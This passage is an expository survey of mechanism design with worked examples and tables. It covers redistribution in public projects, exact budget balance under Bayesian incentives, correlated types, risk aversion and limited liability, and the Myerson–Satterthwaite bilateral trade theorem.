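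Guo studies a project that costs 1 and that everyone can use once it is built. Each of n people values it at somewhere between 0 and 1, and each keeps 1/n if it isn't built. It is efficient to build when the values add up to at least 1, so the total value under the efficient decision is the larger of 1 and that sum. Perfect rebates would require each person's h term to include a share of the shortfall, the amount by which the sum falls short of 1. The h term can't include that share because it must not depend on the person's own report, which affects the shortfall.

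Guo measures a mechanism by the share of the first-best total that people are guaranteed to keep. For three people, the best possible share is 2/3. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) used machine learning to search for mechanisms for larger groups, and Guo has since combined neural networks with an exact check of the worst case to find the best mechanisms for up to five people. For large groups of n people, the best earlier guarantee was (n + 1)/(2n), which falls towards one half as n grows. Another of Guo's earlier mechanisms approached a full share, but only if people's values were fractions with a bounded denominator. If everybody reported 1/n, that mechanism could collect nearly three times the total value at stake.

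The 2026 mechanism has no such restriction, and the share it guarantees tends to 1 as the group grows. It estimates the shortfall by replacing each person's missing report with one drawn at random from the others and averaging over the draws. The error in this estimate is a known function of the unknown total, so the mechanism can estimate the error in the same way and correct for it, then estimate the error that remains, and so on. After m rounds, the error is at most the average report divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m. A final charge prevents any deficit.

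This settles a question that had been open since 2012, but the guarantee improves extremely slowly as the group grows. For a million people, the construction needs about ten rounds, and the error could still be a third of the average report. The older guarantee of one half is more useful for any real town, unless the new mechanism performs much better than its proof guarantees.

### Hiding the payment rule

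*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) balances the budget exactly by having the designer announce several payment rules, each of which balances in every outcome, without saying which one will apply. In the paper's example, three people bid for one item, and the winner pays 6. Two rules would be enough to balance this outcome. Both charge the winner 6, but one gives the money to the second bidder and the other gives it to the third. Each loser gets nothing in the worst case, so the worst-case payments are the same as in the pivotal mechanism. People who judge every report by its worst case therefore have the same reasons to be honest as they do in that mechanism.

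Some bidders are less cautious. A second bidder who thought the two rules equally likely would expect to receive half the price. Because that bidder's own bid sets the price, they would expect to gain by bidding above their true value.

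## Turning balance on average into balance in every outcome

An efficient mechanism can balance its budget exactly if honesty only has to be each participant's best choice on average, rather than against every possible report by the others. Under this weaker, Bayesian guarantee, a designer can take any mechanism that breaks even on average and rewrite its payments so that they add up to zero in every outcome. This doesn't change the decisions or anyone's incentives to be honest and to join.

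A mechanism that balances its budget on average can be turned into one that balances it in every outcome if there are at least two people, their types are independent, they are risk-neutral, and they decide whether to join before learning each other's types. The conversion can fail if types are correlated, people are risk-averse, or their losses are limited.

### Paying for the average effect on others

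In a Groves mechanism, each person's payment varies with the value that the others actually get from the decision, and the h terms usually can't cancel all of that variation. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, avoided this problem by basing each person's payment on their average effect on the others.

Let e_i(t_i) be the others' total value from the efficient decision when person i reports t_i, averaged over everything the others might report. Person i receives e_i(t_i), and the other n − 1 people pay for it in equal shares. Person i also pays a share of what each of the others receives, so

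net receipt of person i = e_i(t_i) − [sum of e_j(t_j) over the others] / (n − 1)

Economists call this the expected externality mechanism. An externality is an effect that one person's choice has on others. D'Aspremont and colleagues trace the result to a 1975 paper by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet and a 1979 chapter by Kenneth Arrow.

The payments add up to zero in every outcome because each person i receives e_i and the other n − 1 people pay equal shares of it. Honesty is best on average if the others are honest. A person's report affects only the decision and her own e_i, since the amount she pays towards the others depends on their reports. Her best report is therefore the one that maximises her own value plus the others' value, averaged over their types. An honest report leads to the decision with the highest total value in every outcome, so it also gives the highest average.

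Bayesian incentives leave room for exact balance because they restrict the h terms less than dominant-strategy incentives do. Dominant-strategy incentives require that h_i not depend on person i's report at all. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show that Bayesian incentives only require that the average of h_i over the others' types not depend on that report. In the expected externality mechanism, a person's report does change her h term in individual outcomes, but the changes average out to zero.

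The four friends who want one ticket can use this mechanism if their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. When a friend reports r, the other three get an average value of 3(1 − r⁴)/4 from the ticket. With the payments between friends netted out, each friend puts the fourth power of their reported value into a pot, the friend with the highest report wins the ticket, and all four divide the pot equally.

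| Value of the ticket | Paid into the pot | Share of the pot | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.212 | 0.444 |
| 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.212 | −0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.212 | −0.150 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.212 | −0.211 |
| Total | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |

A friend with value θ who reports r wins with probability r³. She gets back a quarter of her payment, so the report costs her 3r⁴/4. Her average gain from reporting r is θr³ − 3r⁴/4 plus an amount she can't influence, and it is largest at r = θ.

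Together the friends keep the whole value of the efficient decision, which averages 0.8. With dominant strategies they kept an average of 0.75 by excluding one friend and 0.7 under the Bailey–Cavallo rule. But honesty is no longer always a friend's best choice. If the friend who values the ticket at 0.9 found out that the next-highest report was 0.6, she would report 0.61 and pay 0.10 for her report instead of 0.49. The losers also pay into the pot. If two friends reported 0.9 and 0.89 and the others reported zero, the friend at 0.89 would lose 0.31 and get no ticket.

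Small groups can also collude. Suppose the friends at 0.9 and 0.6 know each other's values, and the one at 0.6 reports zero. The friend at 0.9 still wins whenever she would have won before. The pot shrinks by 0.13, and the pair would have got back half of that, so they gain about 0.065 at the expense of the other two. Safronov (2018), in *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation*, warns that paying each person for their combined effect on everybody else may invite such coalitions. In Safronov's alternative, each pair of people compensate each other directly for their effects on one another. With independent types, anyone who reports honestly is then sure of the average payoff from the efficient decision, whatever strategies the others follow.

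### Converting any mechanism

The expected externality mechanism covers only efficient decisions. *A note on budget balance under interim participation constraints* (Börgers and Norman, 2009) gives a simple proof that, more generally, balance on average and balance in every outcome are equivalent constraints.

The construction is easiest to follow with one buyer and one seller. Start with any mechanism that has Bayesian incentives and breaks even on average. It may make inefficient decisions. Four quantities describe its payments:

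- m_B(v) is what the buyer pays on average when she reports v, taking the average over the seller's cost.
- m_S(c) is what the seller pays on average when he reports c. It is negative if he receives money.
- a_B is the average of m_B(v) over all values v.
- a_S is the average of m_S(c) over all costs c.

Because the mechanism breaks even on average, a_B + a_S = 0. Now leave the decisions alone and replace the payments with

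buyer's new payment = m_B(v) − m_S(c) + a_S

seller's new payment = m_S(c) − m_B(v) + a_B

Each trader now pays their own average minus the other's, plus a constant. When we add the two payments, m_B(v) and m_S(c) cancel, leaving a_S + a_B, which is zero. The budget therefore balances at every pair of reports.

It remains to check that neither trader's position has changed. Suppose the buyer reports some number r, true or false. Averaging over the seller's cost turns m_S(c) into a_S, so her average payment is

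m_B(r) − a_S + a_S = m_B(r)

The buyer's expected payment from reporting r, m_B(r), is the same as under the old mechanism. Her chance x(r) of getting the object is also the same, because the decision rule hasn't changed. A buyer with value v therefore still expects to gain v·x(r) − m_B(r) from reporting r, so whatever report was best for her is still best. Honesty also gives her the same expected gain, so if she was willing to join knowing her own value, she still is. The same argument works for the seller with the roles exchanged. Since each type of each trader expects the same gain as before, so does a trader who signs up before learning his or her type.

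The step that turns m_S(c) into a_S requires independence. Buyers with values 0.9 and 0.2 must assign the same probabilities to the seller's possible costs, or the seller's term would have a different average for each. The comparison of expected gains requires risk neutrality and Bayesian incentives, which together mean that only the average payment for each report matters.

The proof for larger groups is much the same. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* gives it for any number of people from two upwards:

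new payment of person i = m_i(t_i) − [sum of (m_j(t_j) − a_j) over the others] / (n − 1)

The other n − 1 people now offset, in equal shares, the amount by which each person's average payment departs from its overall mean. Everyone else expects each departure to average zero, so nobody's expected payment changes. The new payments add up to the sum of the a terms, which is zero.

With one person, payments balance in every outcome only if they are always zero, because nobody else can make or receive the offsetting payment.

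If the starting mechanism has an average surplus, the designer first hands out the expected surplus as a fixed payment and then converts as before. Therefore, if a designer can carry out a decision rule without an expected deficit, he can also carry it out with exact balance in every outcome. In the pot of fourth powers, for example, four friends bidding under the pivotal mechanism pay an average surplus of 0.6. Returning 0.15 to each and converting the result produces the payments in the table above.

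### The buyer, the seller and the fee of 1/12

To convert the Groves rule with a fee of 1/12 from each trader, we need each trader's average payment given his or her own type.

The buyer pays c when she gets the object, which happens when c is below v, and 1/12 in every case. Averaging over c gives

m_B(v) = v²/2 + 1/12

The seller receives v when he sells, which happens when v is above c, and pays 1/12 in every case. Averaging over v gives

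m_S(c) = −(1 − c²)/2 + 1/12

The overall averages are a_B = 1/4 and a_S = −1/4, which add up to zero as they should. Substituting into the formula for the buyer,

buyer's new payment = v²/2 + 1/12 + (1 − c²)/2 − 1/12 − 1/4 = 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

The seller's new payment is the same amount with a minus sign, so every unit that leaves the buyer reaches the seller. The four pairs from the earlier example now look like this:

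| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Backer's balance before | Buyer now pays seller | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.167 | −0.025 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.067 | 0.305 | 0.295 | −0.195 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.133 | 0.415 | 0.285 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.833 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

Unlike an ordinary price, the payment is due whether or not the object changes hands. A buyer with a value of 0.5 who meets a seller with a cost of 0.6 pays 0.195 without getting the object. When the seller's cost is much higher than the buyer's value, the seller pays the buyer. In the second row, a seller with a cost of 0.5 must sell the object for 0.305.

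The traders agree to this because it is right on average. A buyer with value v who reports r gets the object with probability r and pays r²/2 + 1/12 on average, so she expects to gain vr − r²/2 − 1/12. This is largest at r = v, where it equals

buyer's expected gain = v²/2 − 1/12

seller's expected gain = (1 − c)²/2 − 1/12

These gains are the same as under the Groves rule with fees, so buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with costs above about 0.59 would still refuse to take part if they already knew their types. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that different fees wouldn't help.

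Applied directly to the two traders, the expected externality mechanism gives almost the same rule. A buyer's report of v leads to a trade with every seller whose cost is below v, which costs the seller v²/2 on average, so e_B = −v²/2. A seller's report of c gives the buyer an average value of (1 − c²)/2, so e_S = (1 − c²)/2. The buyer therefore pays

e_S − e_B = 1/2 + (v² − c²)/2

This exceeds the converted payment by 1/4 in every outcome. Adding a constant doesn't change anyone's reasons to be honest, but it does change who gains. With the constant at 1/2, the buyer loses 1/6 on average and the seller gains 1/3, so a buyer wouldn't sign up even before learning her value. If the seller gives back a fixed amount between 1/6 and 1/3, neither loses on average. Giving back 1/4 splits the average gain equally and reproduces the converted rule.

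The constant also depends on how we measure the seller's payoff. Suppose we assign the seller a value of c for keeping the object and zero for selling it, instead of zero for keeping it and −c for selling it. The decisions and incentives are the same, but the formula now gives a payment of (v² − c²)/2, with no constant.

### What the designer has to know

To calculate the averages in the converted payment, the designer must know how likely each type is, and the traders must agree on those probabilities. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call independence a very restrictive condition because it implies that everybody knows what everybody else believes.

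In the earlier example, where buyers' values were really uniform between 1/2 and 1, the mistake about the odds cost the backer money but left the traders honest. Under the converted rule, the budget still balances in every outcome, but sellers who know the true odds no longer report their costs honestly. A seller with a cost of 0.4 sells for sure if he reports anything below 1/2, and his payment falls as his report rises, so he reports 0 and gains 0.08. A seller with a cost of 0.6 does best by reporting 1, so he never sells, even though four in five buyers value the object at more than 0.6.

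So the designer's mistake no longer costs a backer money, but it distorts the decisions. The loss is harder to notice, because the accounts always balance and nobody sees the true costs.

### Letting one person carry the imbalance

D'Aspremont and colleagues offer an alternative to Börgers and Norman's way of converting a mechanism. One participant acts as the insurer for all the others, collecting any surplus and covering any deficit in each outcome. In exchange, the insurer pays the others the average surplus given the insurer's own reported type, split equally among them. If this average is a deficit, the others pay the insurer.

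Whatever the insurer reports, the money coming in equals the money going out on average, so the arrangement doesn't affect the insurer's best report. The others' extra payments depend only on the insurer's type, so their incentives don't change either. The recipe also works when the others' types are correlated with one another, as long as the insurer's type is independent of theirs.

If the starting point is a Groves mechanism, honesty also remains a dominant strategy for everyone except the insurer, because the others' extra payments don't depend on their own reports in any outcome. The insurer gets only the weaker Bayesian guarantee.

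In the trading example, let the seller be the insurer. The balance under the Groves rule with fees is 1/6 less the gains from trade. For a seller with cost c, those gains average (1 − c)²/2. After the payments cancel, the buyer pays the seller

c if they trade, plus (1 − c)²/2 − 1/12 whether or not they trade

This rule works as if the seller names a price c at which the buyer may buy the object. A buyer who can buy at c gains (1 − c)²/2 on average, and she pays that amount in advance, minus 1/12. A buyer with value 0.7 who meets a seller with cost 0.4 pays 0.497 in total. She has no reason to misreport her value even if she knows the seller's cost, because her report decides only whether she buys at c.

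The seller reports his cost honestly because he receives the buyer's average gain, so he wants to make it as large as possible without selling below cost. If he reports r, he receives (1 − r)²/2 in advance and makes r − c if a sale occurs, which has probability 1 − r. His expected total is largest at r = c. Each trader's expected gain given his or her own type is the same as before, so the same buyers and sellers would refuse to join.

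### Who bears the risk

Börgers and Norman interpret their equivalence in terms of the efficient allocation of risk. A mechanism that balances only on average leaves the backer with a gamble whose average payoff is zero. Risk-neutral participants are indifferent to such a gamble, so they can take it over from the backer without compensation. An outside insurer helps only if someone in the group dislikes risk more than the insurer does.

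How the participants share the gamble matters, because splitting every surplus and deficit in half could give the buyer a reason to lie, as the refund did under the pivotal mechanism. In the conversion, the buyer instead takes on a part that depends on the seller's type and averages to zero from her point of view. Lamba describes balance in every outcome as the absence of an outside insurer, with the buyer and seller insuring each other.

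Under the Groves rule with fees, neither trader can lose more than 1/12, but after the conversion a buyer can lose up to 1/4 and a seller almost 3/4. The seller loses the most when his cost is close to 1 and the buyer's value is slightly higher, because he then has to sell the object for about 1/4. If the seller acts as insurer, his gain is certain once he has reported his cost, but the buyer can lose up to 5/12.

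The traders don't face more risk, however, as measured by standard deviation. Before either knows his or her type, the standard deviation of each trader's gain is about 0.24 under the Groves rule with fees and 0.22 after the conversion. With the seller as insurer, it is 0.18 for the buyer and 0.15 for the seller. The backer was not really protecting the traders, because it paid each of them the whole gain from trade, less a flat fee, which made their joint gain vary twice as much as the gain from trade itself.

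The same method can make a subsidy constant. Without fees, every type of trader is willing to join the Groves rule, and the backer pays 1/6 on average, but the amount varies from pair to pair. The proof still works if a_B + a_S equals −1/6 instead of zero, and the payments then add up to −1/6 in every outcome. The buyer pays 1/6 + (v² − c²)/2, the seller receives 1/3 + (v² − c²)/2, and the backer covers the difference of 1/6.

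### One constraint instead of infinitely many

The equivalence also helps researchers work out what mechanisms can achieve. With continuous types, balance in every outcome requires infinitely many equations, one for each combination of reports, while balance on average requires only one inequality. If the premises hold, a researcher can solve the problem using the inequality and then adjust the payments so that they balance in every outcome.

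*Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* uses the reduction in this way for markets with many buyers and sellers, in which each trader wants to buy or sell one unit and only some pairs can trade. It defines the second best as the largest average gain from trade under Bayesian incentives, interim participation and exact balance at every combination of reports. After replacing exact balance with balance on average, the paper attaches a Lagrange multiplier to the one remaining budget constraint and looks for the best decision rule at each value of the multiplier. It proves that the second best is always at least half of the first best. No higher guarantee is possible, because the second best can be arbitrarily close to half of the first best in markets with one buyer and one seller.

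The same paper's proof of the reduction depends on payments that can go in either direction. In the trading example, the seller sometimes pays the buyer, and buyers sometimes pay without getting anything. An ordinary marketplace might not be able to enforce such payments. The paper leaves open whether the guarantee of one half survives if buyers can only pay and sellers can only receive, or if nobody may lose once everyone's type is known.

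## When the conversion fails: correlated types, risk aversion and limits on losses

The conversion replaces each payment with its average over the other people's types. This is harmless if each person assigns the same probabilities to the others' types whatever their own type is, nobody minds risk, and everybody can pay whatever the formula requires.

### Bets on the other person's type

If types are correlated, a person's own type affects what he expects the others to report, so a payment that depends on their reports can be worth more to one type than to another. A designer can use this to make people bet on one another's reports, at odds that are fair to an honest person and bad for a liar. The conversion averages the payments, which would remove these bets and the incentive they give to be honest.

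Suppose two factory owners each know whether their own plant is dirty or clean. Both plants are dirty 40 percent of the time, and both are clean 40 percent of the time. The other 20 percent of the time, one is dirty and one is clean, and either owner is equally likely to have the dirty one. An agency wants to restrict the dirty plants to protect people downstream. A restriction costs an owner 2 if the plant is dirty and 1 if it is clean. A fixed payment for admitting to a dirty plant doesn't work, because it would have to be at least 2 to persuade the owners of dirty plants, and the owners of clean plants would lie for anything above 1.

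A bet on whether the two reports match does work. Each owner receives 1 if they match and pays 4 if they differ. An honest owner sees a match 80 percent of the time and breaks even on average. A liar sees a match only 20 percent of the time and loses 3 on average, more than a restriction costs. The agency pays out 2 when the reports match and collects 8 when they differ, so it also breaks even on average.

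The owners can't run this bet between themselves, because any payment that rewards one of them for a match penalises the other. Let D be the total the second owner pays the first in the two matching outcomes, minus the total he pays in the other two. Averaged over an owner's two types, the payments make honesty worth 0.3D more than lying for the first owner and 0.3D less for the second. But lying about the plant saves an owner 2 half the time and costs him 1 half the time, an average gain of 0.5. To keep both owners honest, 0.3D and −0.3D would both have to be at least 0.5, which is impossible.

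### Condition C

D'Aspremont and colleagues (2004) identify the beliefs that always allow a designer to balance the budget. Their condition C holds if, for any function R that assigns a positive or negative amount R(t) to each outcome t, some set of payments to the participants adds up to R(t) in every outcome and gives nobody a reason to lie.

If condition C holds, the designer can take any Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism, let R(t) be its surplus, and balance the budget by handing out that surplus through these payments. Neither the mechanism nor the payments give anyone a reason to lie, so combining them doesn't either.

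The condition is also necessary. Suppose a decision is worth R(t)/n to each of the n participants, whatever their types, and the designer charges each of them that amount. Each participant's net payoff is zero regardless of their report, so the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible, and its surplus is R(t). If the designer can replace these charges with balanced payments, then each person's balanced payment plus R(t)/n is a payment of the kind condition C requires.

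With two people, condition C holds only if their types are independent, but efficient decisions can still be possible when it fails. d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (1990), in *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms*, proved that if each person has only two possible types, there is always a mechanism that makes an efficient decision, balances the budget exactly and makes honesty a dominant strategy. The fixed price of 0.5 between traders with two possible values each was an example. The theorem doesn't cover the factory owners because the restriction applies to the plants it hurts most, which is inefficient if only the owners' costs count.

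When two people have more types, even efficient decisions can be impossible to implement with a balanced budget. The same 1990 paper starts from a problem with no balanced dominant-strategy solution and assumes that each person knows the other's value almost for certain. Honesty must then be the best choice against a report that each person can nearly predict, so the Bayesian guarantee becomes about as hard to provide as the dominant-strategy one. No efficient mechanism balances the budget in this case, even if the beliefs change slightly.

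### A third person to hold the stakes

Now add a third factory. Suppose that all three plants are alike 70 percent of the time, and that each of the six mixed patterns has a probability of 5 percent. Any two plants still match 80 percent of the time. The owners adopt a simple rule. If all three reports agree, no money moves. If one report differs from the other two, that owner pays 2.5 to each of the others. This is how the rule looks to the owner of a dirty plant when the others are honest:

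| The other two plants | Probability | Receipt if she reports "dirty" | Receipt if she reports "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dirty | 0.7 | 0 | −5 |
| One of each | 0.2 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Both clean | 0.1 | −5 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | −3 |

Lying costs her 3 and saves her 2, and the budget balances in every outcome. The rule combines three of the earlier bets at half the stakes. Each pair of owners bets on whether their reports match, and the third owner covers the bet. His own report plays no part in it, so he can't influence what he has to cover.

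d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2003), in *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives*, give a recipe for any group of three or more. They arrange the participants in a circle, and each pair of neighbours bets on what the rest of the group will report. Each neighbour's reported type implies some probability for what the rest did report. The one whose type gave it the lower probability pays the other the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. A person who wants the highest expected logarithm does best by stating his true probabilities, so honesty pays. Neighbours only pay each other, so the budget always balances. With two people, there is nobody else to bet on.

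The recipe works for nearly all beliefs (an open dense set) if each participant has at least two possible types and finitely many. If the stakes are high enough, participants gain more from honesty than from changing the decision, so the designer can carry out any decision, including one that hurts them. The designer must know everyone's beliefs exactly, but beyond that needs to know only the most anyone would pay to change the decision.

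Condition C also holds if any two members of the group have types that are independent of each other, or if one member has only one possible type. Failures are hard to find in groups of three or more, but the 2003 paper constructs one with three people, each with four possible types, where no efficient mechanism balances the budget.

### Bets that people join willingly

All these results assume that people either have to take part or sign up before they learn their types. If they can refuse after learning their types, a designer can still use bets, provided people who report honestly break even on them on average.

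Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s how much a seller can gain from such bets. If each bidder must accept a bet on the others' reports that breaks even on average when he is honest and loses money on average when he lies, the seller learns every bidder's value. He can then charge the winner the full value, so the bidders earn nothing from their private information. This works if no type's beliefs are a weighted mixture of other types' beliefs. Otherwise, those other types could together imitate that type without leaving any statistical trace.

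In Crémer and McLean's scheme the seller takes the other side of the participants' bets, and he could break even on average by returning his expected takings in advance. *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus* (Kosenok and Severinov, 2008) studies the case where the participants have to cover the bets themselves. If one person's losses are paid to another, the second has a reason to misreport so that the first person's honest report looks false.

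Their solution requires a second condition, identifiability. Whenever the reports follow a pattern other than the one honesty would produce, at least one person must report some type that he could not be reporting falsely if everyone else were honest. The designer can safely pay the fines to that person. If both conditions hold, a designer can carry out any decision whose total value isn't negative on average, with exact balance and with everyone willing to join after learning their own type. The designer can also divide the gain among people and types in any way. If either condition fails, there are some values for which the designer cannot carry out the efficient decision on those terms.

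Condition C alone isn't enough here. If the type of the person who covers a bet is correlated with the bettors' types, then for some of his types he will expect to lose on the arrangement and will refuse to join.

Two people, such as a buyer and a seller, can never satisfy both conditions, because identifiability then requires independent types and Crémer and McLean's condition fails when types are independent. With three people who have two types each, 87.5 percent of possible beliefs are identifiable. For larger groups or more types, nearly all beliefs satisfy both conditions, as long as nobody has more types than there are combinations of the others' types.

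Even a tiny correlation can be enough for efficient trade to fund itself. Kosenok and Severinov (2004), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, an earlier version of the work, consider a market with two buyers and two sellers. Suppose each buyer's value is 1 or 0.05 and each seller's cost is 0.95 or 0, all equally likely and independent. Efficient trade then gains 0.66 on average, but the traders must receive at least 0.71 on average to join and be honest, so trade can't fund itself. Now suppose the probability of the best outcome, with two high values and two low costs, rises from 6.25 to 6.26 percent, and that of the worst outcome falls to 6.24 percent. By their theorem, efficient trade with exact balance and willing traders becomes possible.

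### Exact beliefs and very large payments

A hundredth of a percentage point seems unlikely to matter so much in a real market, and the usual objection is that the theorem depends on unrealistic payments. In the example of the three factory owners, if two plants match 50.5 percent of the time instead of 80, enforcing a restriction that costs 2 requires the odd one out to pay each of the others at least 100. An honest owner is the odd one out about a quarter of the time, and would then owe at least 200.

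As under the converted rule, a mistake about the odds distorts decisions, but the budget still balances. If the agency sets the payment at 2.5 but plants match only 60 percent of the time, lying costs the owner of a dirty plant 1 and saves 2, so owners don't report their dirty plants.

Even if the probabilities are right, all three owners could report "clean" whatever the truth. No money would then move, nobody would face a restriction, and no owner would gain by deviating alone. The 2003 paper shows, however, that for nearly all beliefs a designer can choose payments that leave only one equilibrium.

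The claim that "nearly all" beliefs work also assumes that a person's value determines his beliefs. Kosenok and Severinov acknowledge that it fails if two people with the same value can have different beliefs, as Zvika Neeman and Aviad Heifetz have shown. d'Aspremont and Crémer study intermediate cases, in which some types share beliefs and others don't. Bets can reveal which group of types a person belongs to, but not which type within the group. The decision therefore has to be efficient within each group, while the designer can choose freely between groups.

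D'Aspremont and Crémer answer the objection about beliefs by pointing out that many internet applications run the same mechanism repeatedly, which provides reliable data on how types are distributed. This helps an advertising exchange much more than an agency that regulates three factories once. On the size of payments, Kosenok and Severinov cite work by Richard McLean and Andrew Postlewaite showing that small payments suffice when each person is "informationally small", meaning that the others' reports reveal nearly everything anyway. But that result doesn't require exact balance, so it leaves the problem of balanced budgets open.

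### What risk aversion costs

The conversion works without bets for the buyer and seller with independent types, as long as they don't mind risk. If they do, a backer can insure them in a way that an exactly balanced rule can't.

Under the Groves rule with a fee of 1/12, a buyer with value v expects to gain v²/2 − 1/12. The backer could guarantee her that gain. If she gets the object, she pays v minus the guaranteed gain. If she doesn't, she receives the guaranteed gain, or pays it if it is negative. The seller gets the same kind of guarantee. Average payments stay the same, so the backer still breaks even on average. Risk aversion gives traders more reason to be honest, because a trader's gain becomes uncertain only if she lies.

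With exact balance, the two traders' gains add up to the actual gain from trade, which varies from pair to pair, so at least one trader must bear risk. Under the converted rule, the gain of a trader who knows his or her own type has a variance of 1/36 on average. If traders value a gamble at its average minus its variance, this risk reduces the value of the gain to each trader by 1/36 on average, a third of the average gain of 1/12.

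The traders can reduce this cost by removing the backer and each taking half of every surplus or deficit. Under the full guarantee, the backer's balance averages zero for each value the buyer might have and for each cost the seller might have, so the split leaves each trader's average payment unchanged, whatever they report. The variance falls to 1/360 and the cost to a thirtieth of the average gain. The cost of exact balance can thus be small, but it depends on which balanced payments the designer chooses, a choice that doesn't matter to risk-neutral traders.

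Risk aversion can also lead buyers to misreport their values. Under the converted rule, a buyer with these preferences and a value of 0.5 does best by reporting about 0.54, because a higher report makes her gain less variable. A designer can also use risk deliberately. Maskin and Riley study auctions with risk-averse buyers, where making low bids risky is one way for the seller to keep eager buyers from bidding like reluctant ones.

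Much less is known about exact balance when people dislike risk. The 1990 paper by d'Aspremont and colleagues calls the move beyond utility equal to value plus money "a major issue" and leaves it for later work. More is known about Crémer and McLean's bets. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), Jacques Robert showed that a seller can no longer extract the full value if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability, meaning a cap on what they can lose. The 2003 paper adds that extraction also fails if each bidder's payment can depend only on the bids.

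### When losses have a limit

The converted payments sometimes charge people who get nothing, which an ex post participation constraint forbids. If a buyer and seller don't trade, neither may lose, and whatever one pays the other receives, so no money can change hands. If they do trade, the buyer must pay the seller a price between the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v.

Requiring that traders never lose doesn't always do harm, since the direct version of the midpoint game already meets this constraint. But traders who can never lose also never expect to lose, so the constraint implies the interim one. It therefore rules out efficient trade in the uniform example, even when traders sign up before learning their types.

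Under a milder limit on losses, exact balance can be strictly harder to achieve than balance on average. Suppose the traders sign up early, they always trade when they should, and nobody may ever lose more than 1/12. The Groves rule with fees meets this limit if a backer covers the imbalance, but no exactly balanced rule can.

The proof uses the traders who expect to gain the least. Any efficient rule that breaks even and respects the limit has to give each type the same expected gain as the Groves rule with fees. A buyer with a value below 0.1 therefore has an expected gain at most 0.005 above −1/12, the lowest gain the limit allows, and so does a seller with a cost above 0.9. When two such traders meet, they don't trade, so their gains add up to zero, which is 1/6 above the lowest total the limit allows. Traders in each group meet someone from the other group one time in ten, so these meetings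 alone would raise the two groups' average gains by a combined 1/60, or about 0.017. The averages can rise by at most 0.01 combined, so no such rule exists.

Balancing the budget exactly therefore requires a looser limit on losses. Splitting the backer's balance in half keeps every loss within 1/4, whereas the seller can lose almost 3/4 under the converted rule.

Limits on losses do the most damage to bets on correlated types, because those bets rely on large fines. With plants that match 80 percent of the time, the three owners' rule works only if the odd one out can pay at least 3.33 in total. Danau and Vinella's *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design under limited liability* studies a related contract between a principal and one agent whose type is correlated with a public signal. Without limits, the principal can get the best possible result with a lottery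 that rewards each type for one value of the signal and punishes it equally for all the others. With limited liability, that lottery is the one most likely to deter small lies. Deterring all lies is harder because of the intermediate types.

Severinov and Song (2010), in *Ex-Post Individually Rational, Budget-Balanced Mechanisms*, require both exact budget balance and that nobody loses in any outcome. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for a decision rule to be possible under both requirements, and an algorithm that checks a given rule and calculates how much each participant earns from private information.

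## Bilateral trade: a shortfall even on average

For a risk-neutral buyer and seller with independent types, balancing the budget in every outcome is no harder than balancing it on average. But even balance on average can be impossible when trade must be efficient and voluntary. The Groves rule with a fee of 1/12 from each trader fails because some traders refuse to join once they know their types. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that every other efficient mechanism that balances the budget on average has the same problem.

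### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has six premises:

- The buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent.
- Each number can fall anywhere in some interval (its density is positive throughout), and the two intervals overlap, so trade is sometimes efficient and sometimes not.
- Both traders are risk-neutral, and their utility is value plus money.
- Honesty only has to be best on average.
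- Each trader can refuse to join after learning his or her own type.
- Nobody outside the pair contributes money.

Under these premises, no mechanism transfers the object exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. By the revelation principle, the result applies to every bargaining procedure, including any that satisfies the stricter conditions of dominant-strategy incentives or ex post participation.

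### Why the money runs short

The proof starts with what honesty costs. Let x(v) be the chance that a buyer who reports v gets the object, and let U(v) be her expected gain from reporting v truthfully. A buyer with a value of 0.7 could report 0.6. She would then gain as much as a buyer with a value of 0.6, plus an extra 0.1 whenever she got the object, so honesty requires that

U(0.7) ≥ U(0.6) + 0.1 × x(0.6)

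A buyer with a value of 0.6 could report 0.7, so U(0.7) also can't exceed U(0.6) + 0.1 × x(0.7). The same two limits hold for any two values, however close, so the buyer's expected gain must rise with her value at the rate x(v). Once the designer has decided who trades, the only thing left to choose is the expected gain of the buyer with the lowest value. The same is true of the seller, whose expected gain falls as his cost rises, at a rate equal to his chance of selling.

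In the running example, efficient trade gives a buyer with value v a chance v of getting the object, and a seller with cost c a chance 1 − c of selling it. So

buyer's expected gain = u_B + v²/2

seller's expected gain = u_S + (1 − c)²/2

where u_B is the expected gain of a buyer with a value of 0, and u_S that of a seller with a cost of 1. Both v²/2 and (1 − c)²/2 average 1/6, so together the traders expect u_B + u_S + 1/3. Trade produces only 1/6 on average. Without outside money, u_B + u_S must be −1/6, so at least one of these two types expects to lose and refuses to join.

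For other distributions, let F1(t) be the probability that the seller's cost is at most t, and F2(t) the probability that the buyer's value is at most t. Then the theorem's key equation is

u_B + u_S = −∫ (1 − F2(t)) F1(t) dt

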